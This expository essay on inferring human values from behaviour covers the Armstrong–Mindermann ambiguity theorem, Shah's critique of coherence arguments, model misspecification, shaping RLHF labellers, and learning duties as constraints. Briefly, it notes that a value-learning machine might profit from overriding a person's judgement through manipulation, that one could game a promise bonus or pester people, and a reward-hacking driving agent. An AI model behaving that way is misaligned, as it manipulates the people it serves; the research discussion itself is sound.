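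This is a small case of a general bound. For any policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest loss possible in that environment. Armstrong and Mindermann take the bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's conference submission, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), thought their theorem was so close to the earlier one that the paper should emphasise its argument about simplicity instead.

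The bound describes the worst case and allows any reward function, including one under which Rosa hates every meal she has ever chosen. Ruling that one out requires assuming something about how rational she is.

Helpers can also change the behaviour they are learning from. Suppose a company shows Rosa a manipulative advert and she starts eating cake at home. Her behaviour fits a pair in which she is still rational and now wants the cake, but it also fits one in which her wants are unchanged and the advert has overridden her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine uncertain between such pairs may even calculate that it would gain from overriding her. It could steer her towards something easy to supply, as long as there is a small chance that she wants it.

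### Why the simplest explanation is the wrong one

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A learner who prefers simple explanations assigns lower probability to pairs with longer programs, typically halving the probability for each extra bit.

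Suppose the shortest program for Rosa's whole policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Any pair that fits her can produce that policy if we add a short instruction, say 100 bits, to feed the reward function into the behavioural model. A pair that fits must therefore be at least 999,900 bits long, or we would have a shorter program for the policy. We can build the greedy pair by adding another 100 bits to the policy program, which give 1 to whatever the program chooses and 0 to everything else, then pick the option with the highest number. This pair is 1,000,100 bits long, at most 200 bits longer than the shortest pair that fits. The other two degenerate pairs are about as short.

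The true explanation need not be the shortest, even if Rosa's values and habits produce her behaviour. In that case, the shortest program for her policy will probably work through those values and habits too, and the greedy pair can contain that program and reward whatever actions it outputs.

A pair that separates Rosa's values from her errors must contain more information, because it implies how far her choices fall short of her values in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of their values would have to include how large this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

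Even if a learner found the true pair, it could not use simplicity to choose between that pair and its opposite. The opposite pair reverses the sign of every reward, and its behavioural model reverses the signs back before using them, so it gives the same behaviour and takes only a few more bits to describe.

These lengths depend on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the single digit 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of digits. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list or reversing a sign, have short programs. They don't specify how short, and they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. The reviewer who mentioned Everitt's theorem asked for an upper limit on the number of extra bits. Each extra bit allowed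 doubles the number of possible programs, so if the limit is high, being "among the simplest" means little. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold.

In everyday programming languages, finding the largest number takes a few lines, so the degenerate pairs are reliably short. The claim that the true pair is much longer is less certain, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture in the later version of their paper. If a short rule could extract Rosa's values from her policy, the claim would be false, and the true pair would be only about as short as the degenerate ones. To make it the shortest, someone would have to choose a language that favoured it, which would require knowing which pair was true.

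Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting running time needn't penalise the greedy pair. As defined, the pair consults Rosa's policy once for each food, but a program can recognise this pattern and consult the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of just one half fails because every degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex also fails, because we can combine degenerate pairs, for instance by using the indifferent pair at parties and the greedy pair at home.

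In physics, a choice between theories with identical predictions is harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could still use it to plot a satellite's orbit correctly. The choice does matter to Rosa's friend, because he needs her reward function to decide what to put on her plate. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects more broadly that the relevance of Occam's razor to decision making is obscure. It quotes a recent defence of the razor from statistical learning theory that does not assume the truth is simple. But that kind of defence is about learning from samples, so it does not help Rosa's friend, who has nothing left to learn from her meals.

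### Utility over whole histories

A similar construction appeared in a debate about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Some people had reasoned from coherence arguments, which try to show that anyone who does not maximise expected utility will do worse than they could have. Suppose a man would pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. He can end up with his original apple and three pennies fewer. They argued that a very capable system would avoid such losses, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue some goal.

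Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objected to the last step. For any system, we can define a utility function that, after each history of events, assigns 1 to the action the system takes and 0 to every other action. The system then gets the highest possible utility at every step. A robot that only twitches maximises utility in this sense, although nobody would say it was trying to achieve anything. The man with the apple is no longer irrational either, since he may assign the highest utility to exactly that series of swaps.

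This is the greedy pair again, with the whole past in place of "at a party" or "at home". Because no history occurs twice, no two choices can conflict, just as no two meal choices can conflict if an observer adds the date to the description of every meal. Shah still thinks expected-utility theory has content. Someone with probabilities and a consistent ranking can use it to choose between gambles, and it rules out more behaviour if utility depends only on the state of the world at a given time. But he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility takes that form. He would expect a system that contained and maximised an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that fits inside a machine has to be fairly simple.

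The replies mostly accept the construction but dispute its importance. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, holds that the arguments still give a reason to expect advanced systems to become goal-directed, even if they don't prove that they must. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with Shah that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, and raises the possibility that the force towards goal-directed behaviour is too weak to matter.

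One could also object that a system that only twitched would never get through training, because developers train systems by grading results. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a system, but notes that this is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from any theorem about utility.

Developers can give the claim content by restricting what the reward may depend on. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) studies reward models that score each answer to a question independently of the answer it is compared with. Such a model can fail because no set of scores fits a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. The paper separates a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from representing different answers as the same. The other comes from pooled preferences that no single reward function fits, and it can remain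 even when the representation keeps every distinction between answers.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Suppose Rosa's friend thinks it 90 per cent likely that she gives in to temptation at parties, and 10 per cent likely that she is too fearful at home. After a thousand meals, the probabilities are still 90 and 10, because both explanations predict every meal with certainty. Whatever he concludes about her values therefore comes from what he assumed before he observed her.

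Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions. They are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can deduce them from behaviour alone. The friend might assume, for example, that people choose worse in a crowd than in private, which would favour temptation over fear as the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this problem to David Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

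People nevertheless judge one another's mistakes routinely, and they often agree. If a man searches the house for glasses he is wearing, nobody thinks he enjoys searching. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn by observation. A machine could in principle use these assumptions too.

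The agreement is far from complete. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which subjects disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when an experimenter argued for one answer. So a machine that copies our judgements of error needs a rule for whose judgements to copy, and at what moment. Even where everyone agrees, we may all be wrong in the same way, and the theorem gives us no way to check.

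### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

One possible assumption is that a person's goal is obvious in some tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who assumed that she made only random errors could not tell whether she underestimated the work or wanted to miss the deadline. If she also runs late on tasks that she clearly wants to finish on time, the observer can learn that she underestimates how long things take, and allow for this when her goal is unknown.

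This also assumes that she plans the same way on both kinds of task. That assumption alone doesn't exclude the perverse pair, because someone could pursue the opposite of her reward on every task. So the researchers also assumed either that they knew the goals in some tasks or that the person was close to optimal.

They tested both methods on simulated agents that moved around a 14-by-14 grid, in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, put too much weight on immediate rewards, or were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each type also had a version that chose with random noise. A neural network learned how the agents planned, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards from the agents' behaviour. To score each method, they planned a perfect route using the inferred rewards and measured how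 much true reward it collected.

| What the learner assumed | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over all agents |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67% |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| The goals are known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 90% |
| No goals are known, but the agent is close to optimal | 86% |
| No goals are known, and the agent may plan in any way | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. The learner that could adjust both halves of the pair inferred rewards that were almost worthless, although it predicted the agents' moves in new grids at least as well as the other learners did.

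Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because an exact planning algorithm used in place of the network recovered 98 per cent of the reward from a perfect agent, against about 87 per cent for the learned versions. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their fuller results are more favourable to learning. The exact algorithm scored between 88 and 99 per cent with agents who had a bias but no noise, but it sometimes fell below 10 per cent with noisy agents and averaged only 72 per cent over all agents. The experiment also used simulated agents whose biases stayed the same from task to task. Real people's biases probably differ between tasks, as the researchers admit, and somebody still has to say which goals are obvious.

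### Fixing one half of the pair

An observer who knows the goal can learn the rest of the pair. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a similar method for learning beliefs. Suppose a system always picks whichever of two treatments it expects to do more good by a known measure. An experimenter can change the circumstances, note when the system switches treatments, and work out what it expects each treatment to do. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt extends the method to a certain class of agents. The method works only because the utility is known, just as an observer can infer beliefs from bets only after settling what the money is worth to the bettor.

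The other half of the problem is harder to fix, because few people choose in a way that anyone can state exactly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still finding out how to act well. If an observer assumes only that her average loss from acting badly shrinks to zero over time, he can infer her preferred action in each situation, but nothing general about how she ranks the others. If he instead assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, he can estimate her whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often she encounters each situation. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would already know the value of every action, which is an odd thing to assume about someone who is still learning.

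An observer may also see error where there is none. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) examines people who cannot rank some of their options. Suppose Rosa cares about taste and health but has no settled way to trade one against the other. When she has to choose between cake and salad, she takes each about half the time. She always prefers a version of the cake with better icing and a little less sugar to the ordinary one, but she still chooses it over salad only about half the time. No single reward function with a fixed level of noise fits these choices, because if both cakes tie with salad, they should tie with each other. An observer who assumes that Rosa has a complete ranking will therefore conclude that she makes more mistakes with some pairs of foods than with others. She has made no mistakes, and a friend who tried to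 correct her choices would be deciding for her how to trade taste against health.

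## How wrong do inferred values become when the model of the person is wrong?

No behavioural model describes people exactly, and researchers call the mismatch misspecification. A bad model can be hard to notice, because an algorithm can predict nearly everything a person does and still be wrong about what she wants.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An algorithm that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. An algorithm that knows about her goal but wrongly expects her to take two days off is correct only 98 per cent of the time. An analyst who chose the more accurate algorithm would choose the one that is wrong about her values, and a machine that relied on it might give her more of the boring work.

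More detailed records could help. A student working towards an exam will probably keep to the syllabus, while one studying for pleasure may not. Steinhardt and Evans consider this objection reasonable but doubt that the better explanation always predicts better. They point to language modelling, where programs that used only the preceding words had outperformed programs built on sentence structure. The records may also leave out the goal. A website can log every evening a student spends reading course notes, but it seldom has a record of the exam or job that followed.

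### Temptation and delay

In the example of Clara's evenings, a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay. But many people are especially impatient about the immediate future. Psychologists often describe this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away might count for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money counts as only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since 110/32 is more than 100/31. On the thirtieth day, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

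*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applied this to people choosing where to eat. Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 6 to Tess and a doughnut is worth 4, and the doughnut shop is one step before the café. Here are the discounted values if each step adds one unit of delay.

| Where Tess is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps from the doughnut shop | 4/5 = 0.8 | 6/6 = 1 |
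| At the door of the doughnut shop | 4/1 = 4 | 6/2 = 3 |

She sets out for the café and ends up with a doughnut. An observer who allows only for random mistakes will conclude that she prefers doughnuts. Her friend Uma has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The same observer might think that Uma likes walking.

Evans and colleagues wrote an algorithm that estimates a person's preferences and her discounting together. Given three trips, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café, it estimated a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. When the algorithm left out hyperbolic discounting, it inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat one trip as noise. The researchers also showed 120 people routes like Tess's and Uma's, along with two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the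 highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

The algorithm makes a normative assumption by treating a person's undiscounted numbers as her preferences and the discounting as a bias. Someone who thought Tess wanted the doughnut once she could smell it would interpret the same trips differently.

Delay can also make people seem not to care. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who had nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and left it until the last day. A perfectly rational person would do the task at once or never, because waiting only reduces the reward. So an algorithm that assumed rational choice with some noise treated each idle day as evidence that she didn't care. After six days, it assigned almost no probability to finishing being worth the effort to her. When she finished on day nine, its estimate returned to roughly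 where it had started, because it now attributed all nine days to noise. An algorithm that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

### False beliefs and options nobody noticed

An algorithm that ignores what people know can misread them, just as an observer who ignored Romeo's beliefs would misread him. It might infer that a man who keeps forgetting his password intends to keep resetting it. If Uma's longer route passes a closed noodle shop, she may be taking it to avoid doughnuts, or because she wants noodles and thinks the shop is open.

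An observer can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a supermarket that sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, and the other is cheaper, plainer and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

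Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether she prefers the flashy pack or the plain one, and assumes she picks the one she prefers 88 per cent of the time. One purchase of the flashy pack moves the odds to about 7 to 1 that she prefers it, and a second moves them to more than 50 to 1. If the robot knew that she had seen only the flashy pack, the odds would still be even, since she would have bought it whatever she preferred. More data from the same supermarket would only make the mistaken robot more confident.

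Freedman and colleagues simulated a person demonstrating a route on four grids and a robot inferring her reward function from it while assuming the wrong menu of routes. The wrong menu typically made no difference to how well the robot then performed. The robot did worst when the person's menu lacked the best route and her menu and the robot's assumed menu each included routes that the other lacked. Its losses could then be ten times as large as in the milder cases.

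In a fifth grid, which contained lava and a square labelled as the goal, a small misunderstanding reduced the robot's reward. The person took "goal" to mean that she had to finish there, so she demonstrated a long route that touched the lava. In the robot's model, she could also have avoided both the goal and the lava, so it misinterpreted her choice. It later lost 0.67 units of reward because of this error, compared with the 2 units that reaching the goal was worth.

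Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors cancel out on average. This requires that the person would choose the same option from her actual menu as from the one the robot assumes, and that the robot is as likely to overestimate her menu as to underestimate it in the corresponding way. I doubt that real errors are so balanced, because a robot that can see the whole shelf will more often overestimate what a shopper noticed. Some errors are easy to detect, though. If she picks something that the robot's model ruled out, the model must be wrong, and the robot can fall back on a safe policy.

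### When do small errors stay small?

Skalse and Abate believe that nobody will ever remove all misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They therefore ask whether a mostly accurate behavioural model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. For each standard model, they derive the exact conditions under which a person's policy can differ from the model without causing faulty inferences about her reward.

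Some errors are harmless, such as a wrong β when the observer only wants to rank Clara's policies. A wrong discount factor can do more damage. Suppose an observer knows that Clara's gap in value between watching and sleeping is 1 and that an episode is worth 3 to her, but thinks her discount factor is 0.9 when it is 0.5. He solves 3 − 0.9c = 1 and concludes that a tired day costs her about 2.2, when it costs her 4. He would expect her to accept a tired day in return for a treat worth 3 on the same day, but she would refuse.

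Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied larger errors. They simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inference against it. Some of these people were short-sighted, and others were too optimistic, overestimated their control over events, or reacted unevenly to gains and losses. An observer who treated them as merely noisy could reach worse conclusions than if he had ignored their behaviour and kept his initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may go to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond her planning horizon. The observer thinks she considered both, and infers that the small one is worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

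An observer who knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength often still did better than one who assumed only noise. The same was true in two tests where the observer knew the person was short-sighted but was wrong about the form it took.

Chan and colleagues were more surprised to find that biased people could reveal more about their rewards than rational ones, provided the observer had the right model of the bias. They simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions that differed in how much she cared about speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two cars whatever her reward function, so watching her removed only 0.3 per cent of the observer's uncertainty about it. When she planned three steps ahead, she drove off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and watching her removed 50 per cent. The observer could learn this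 much only because he knew exactly how far ahead she planned.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how wrong an inferred reward function can be when the model of the person is close to the truth. Their first result covers actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any record of such actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong.

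Suppose the record shows a driver turning the wheel by 12.3 degrees, and that drivers with one unusual goal are far more likely than the model predicts to choose angles very close to 12.3, but otherwise behave as it predicts. The range of angles is so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions. But the recorded turn falls within that range, so it is strong evidence of the unusual goal, which an observer using the standard model will miss. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the specific actions in the record.

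Their second result is that, under certain conditions, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the divergence between the model and the person's real behaviour. Divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and halving it halves the upper limit on the error. The main condition, strong log-concavity, means roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive to someone, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that does not. They also assume that the data single out one reward function, which sets aside the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate study.

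Hong and colleagues also give a limit on how much divergence a wrong discount factor can cause, but it can be too weak to use. If an observer uses 0.9 for Clara when the true value is 0.5, the formula allows a divergence of up to 128. If he predicted that she would watch on 73 per cent of nights and she watched on 5 per cent, the divergence would be only about 1.1.

Their experiments are more encouraging than this limit. Ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and they tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then tried to infer the pad's position from the policy's behaviour, using models that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation itself. The closer the model was to the players' behaviour, the smaller the error. But the researchers had only one number to infer, and they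 improved the model by mixing in more of the true behaviour, which someone trying to improve a model of real people doesn't have.

### Judging the result or the decision

When people compare clips of a machine's behaviour, the learner needs a model of how they judge. The usual model assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward, called the partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available.

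Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another shows a car that escapes such a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second. The second also has lower regret, because its driver did as well as the situation allowed.

Knox and colleagues compared the two models in a game about a delivery van. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most moves lost a point or two. The researchers taught people the rules and points, asked them to compare short clips, and kept 1,812 answers from 50 people. The regret model predicted these answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for total reward (lower is better), but neither model did very well. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the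 actual answers was about 57 per cent for regret and 54 per cent for total reward, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin.

Small differences in prediction still affected what the learner inferred from the answers. With about 18 to 90 answers, it more often found a reward function that led to near-perfect deliveries if it assumed regret rather than total reward. With about 180 or more, it always found one under either assumption. The researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help the total-reward model. Without those clips, the reward functions learned with that model led to worse driving than moving at random.

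The main reason is that, under total reward, adding the same amount to every move doesn't change the predicted comparisons between clips of equal length, just as adding 5 to every answer's score doesn't. But if each move loses 1 point and the learner adds 2, a van gains a point for every move and does best by driving around for ever and never making the delivery. Regret avoids this problem because the added points change which decisions count as good, and so change the predicted comparisons.

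### Training people to fit the model

All these studies try to fit the model to the person, or measure the damage when it doesn't fit. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (last revised in April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to fit the person to the model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which includes training on comparisons.) They used the delivery game again and tried to get people to judge clips by total reward or by regret.

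They did this in three ways. In the first experiment, with about 40 people per group, they showed each clip's total reward or regret beside it. In the second, they taught groups of ten to work out one of these quantities and use it. In the third, with groups of nine, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by total reward, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage them to judge by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

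| What the researchers changed | Target | Did answers fit the target better? | Did the learner find better rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed the quantity | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people | Total reward | Yes | No, worse |
| Trained people | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then switched to another game | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
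| Trained people, then switched to another game | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
| Changed the question | Total reward | Slightly | Yes |
| Changed the question | Regret | Slightly, perhaps by chance | Yes |

The last column is based on the researchers' reading of performance curves, not on a statistical test, and it doesn't always match the column before it. When the researchers trained people to judge by total reward, their answers fitted the model much better, yet the learner did worse with those answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity in total reward. If a model leaves out something that matters, people who follow the model more closely may leave that out of their answers too.

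Changing the wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would judge each path by how much it improved the van's prospects, including any luck along the way. But the clearest change was towards judging by regret, which ignores luck.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they leave a person's reward function alone and change only how she uses it to answer. This is plausible within the game, where they had taught everyone the points before asking for comparisons. But the participants were applying a scoring system the researchers had given them, so the experiment cannot show what the same training would do to someone's own values. A labeller who compares two answers from a language model has no such list of points, so training her would again raise Lambert's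 question of whether she is applying her own values or her instructions.

The questions also elicit different judgments. Someone can be delighted to win the lottery and still think it was foolish to buy the ticket. Asking her about outcomes would show that she prefers winning to losing, but we would have to ask about decisions to learn that she thinks people shouldn't play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that researchers could deliberately collect both kinds of answer, since a learner could infer more from both than from either alone. The learner would need a record of which question each answer was for.

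## How can a learner represent action from duty?

Vera has promised to spend Wednesday evening with her friend Will, who is in hospital. Then she hears about a concert on the same night. Without the promise, the concert would be worth 5 to her and the visit 2. She visits Will because she promised.

An algorithm that sees only her choice could describe it in at least three ways:

- **Taste:** Vera likes visiting Will so much that the visit is worth 6.
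- **Bonus:** The visit is worth 2, and keeping a promise adds 4.
- **Rule:** Vera rules out anything that would break a promise, then takes the best of what is left.

All three predict that she visits Will this Wednesday, but they soon come apart.

| Situation | Taste | Bonus | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise stands and the concert is worth 5 | Visit | Visit | Visit |
| Will releases her from the promise | Visit | Concert | Concert |
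| The promise stands and the concert is worth 9 | Concert | Concert | Visit |
| A machine plans an evening for which she has promised nothing | Visit | Promise a visit, then make it | Concert |

The last row matters if Vera lets a machine run her diary and send messages for her. With the bonus, a promised visit scores 6 and a concert 5, so the machine would promise Will a visit every evening to collect the extra 4. Its designers could prevent this by replacing the bonus with a penalty of 4 for breaking a promise. Once Vera has promised, the visit still beats the concert by 1, but making promises no longer raises the machine's score. To tell which version is right, an observer would have to see when Vera makes promises as well as whether she keeps them.

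The penalty also gives the machine a reason to pester Will until he releases Vera, because her evening would then be worth 5 instead of 2. The rule gives it the same reason, unless the designers add another rule against pestering.

### Duty as one value among several

The bonus treats keeping promises as one value that Vera weighs against others. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) developed a method for learning such weights, which they call a person's value system. Suppose Vera's two values are enjoyment and fidelity. The concert scores 5 for enjoyment and 0 for fidelity, and the visit scores 2 for enjoyment and 1 for fidelity. She prefers the visit if she gives fidelity more than three times the weight of enjoyment.

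The first step is to learn what each value means in practice. Experts compare pairs of action sequences on one value at a time and say how much better one is than the other. A neural network then fits a reward function for that value to their comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The experts have to give the size of each difference because the learner will later trade the values off against each other. Ranking the visit above the concert on fidelity isn't enough to determine how much enjoyment that difference should outweigh.

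Next, the learner fits the weights to one person's behaviour. It starts with arbitrary weights, computes how someone with those weights would behave, and compares how often that imaginary person and the real one take each action in each situation. It then adjusts the weights to bring these frequencies closer together, and repeats.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated people. In one test, firefighters in a tall building weighed professionalism against "proximity", which means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. After training on 10,000 comparisons, the learner recovered every firefighter's weights to within 0.002. This was easier than learning from real firefighters would be, because the researchers gave the learner each simulated firefighter's exact policy rather than a sample of behaviour.

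The other test used part of Shanghai's road network, where drivers cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One driver gave these values weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the learner inferred about 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It still predicted the driver's routes perfectly, apart from ties. Fast roads saved both fuel and time, so the driver's routes did not reveal which of the two the driver cared about. When the learner compared random pairs of routes, including bad ones, its preferences matched the driver's 95 per cent of the time.

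Vera's learner would have the same trouble if she promised every visit she made. Fidelity and affection for Will would always occur together, and the learner could attribute the missing 4 to either. To tell them apart, it would need to see her visit Will without having promised, or keep a promise to do something else.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that their model is consequentialist. It scores every option and rules none out. Norms can enter the model through their effects, for instance if someone detects and punishes a violation. A norm without such effects makes no difference unless the designers list a value that covers it. The researchers hope the model can reproduce people's decisions even if people reason differently.

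People can also agree on what fidelity means but weigh it differently. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) proposed an algorithm that learns one meaning for each value and groups people who give the values similar weights. It is designed to represent each person's choices well while keeping the groups distinct. They applied it to real people's choices between train journeys.

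### Duty as a constraint

A learner can also look for options that a person has ruled out. Scobee and Sastry take this approach in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the learner already knows the reward function, and that people choose a course of action with probability proportional to exp(reward). Without a constraint, Vera would visit Will only by a chance lapse, about 5 per cent of the time, because the odds favour the concert by exp(3), or about 20 to 1. If a constraint rules out the concert, she is certain to visit. Three promised visits in a row are therefore about 9,400 times more likely with the constraint than without it.

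The inference requires a known reward. If the learner could also change the value of the visit, it could raise that value to 8 and predict each visit with 95 per cent probability, without any constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) distinguishes the two problems in the same way. IRL infers an unknown reward without constraints, whereas inverse constraint learning infers an unknown constraint given a known reward.

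Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds constraints one at a time. At each step, it chooses the constraint that would rule out the most behaviour the learner expected to see, without ruling out anything the person did. It then recalculates what to expect, and stops when another constraint would improve the predictions only slightly.

In a simulated nine-by-nine grid, the algorithm found most of the constraints from 100 routes. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and an agent would have had no reason to make that move. Similarly, Vera would have gone to the concert even without a promise, so if she had promised to go, the learner would have had no evidence that she felt bound.

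The researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. To get the reward function, they first applied ordinary IRL to people crossing the same floor when it was empty. The algorithm then detected the obstacle from the volunteers' routes around it, but also wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden. Vera's learner could likewise first estimate her tastes from evenings for which she had promised nothing.

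Those three squares are an example of a general problem. Forbidding something the person was never seen to do always improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, so the best-fitting constraint forbids everything they were not seen to do. Designers can avoid this by listing plausible constraints in advance, or by penalising long lists, as in the version of the method in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Scobee and Sastry rely on stopping early.

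Their method also requires that the person has never broken the rule. If Vera once went to a concert when she had promised to visit, the learner could no longer infer that she forbids herself to break promises, no matter how many others she had kept.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to settings with too many situations to check one by one. A neural network gives each action in each situation a number between 0, for forbidden, and 1, for permitted. A simulated agent learns to earn as much of the known reward as it can within those limits. The researchers then compare its behaviour with the expert's and adjust the network, raising the numbers for what the expert does and lowering them for what only the agent does. They repeat these steps until the agent behaves like the expert.

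In one test, an agent was supposed to drive round a track and earned 3 points each time it drove onto a golden tile. It could earn more by moving back and forth on one tile, but it stopped doing this after learning constraints from an expert who drove round the track. In two other tests, simulated robots learned not to move backwards past a certain point, although moving backwards was easier than moving forwards.

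A rival method, which added the constraint to the reward, did equally well in these tests. The researchers then transferred the constraints learned from a four-legged robot to a robot with a different body and task, and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. With the constraints from Anwar and colleagues' method, both new robots performed as well as experts. With the rival method's constraints, they broke no rules but did worse than robots given no constraints, apparently because those constraints forbade too much. This is a practical reason to keep duties separate from tastes, so that Vera's rule about promises could also apply to someone who hates concerts.

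More recent papers relax some of the assumptions. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer people's different tastes and their shared constraints together. Their algorithm estimates which kind of person produced each route, updates its estimate of each kind's tastes, and then searches for places that everyone avoids. They tested it on 20 shuffled routes across a small grid, half from a simulated walker who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. It correctly inferred that neither could cross water, but it also labelled as forbidden some ordinary squares that neither had visited.

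Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, try to balance caution against the chance of a high reward from steps that may be unsafe. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that existing methods may need many demonstrations, and tests an alternative on simulated vehicles and a robot arm.

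### Duty as a shared norm

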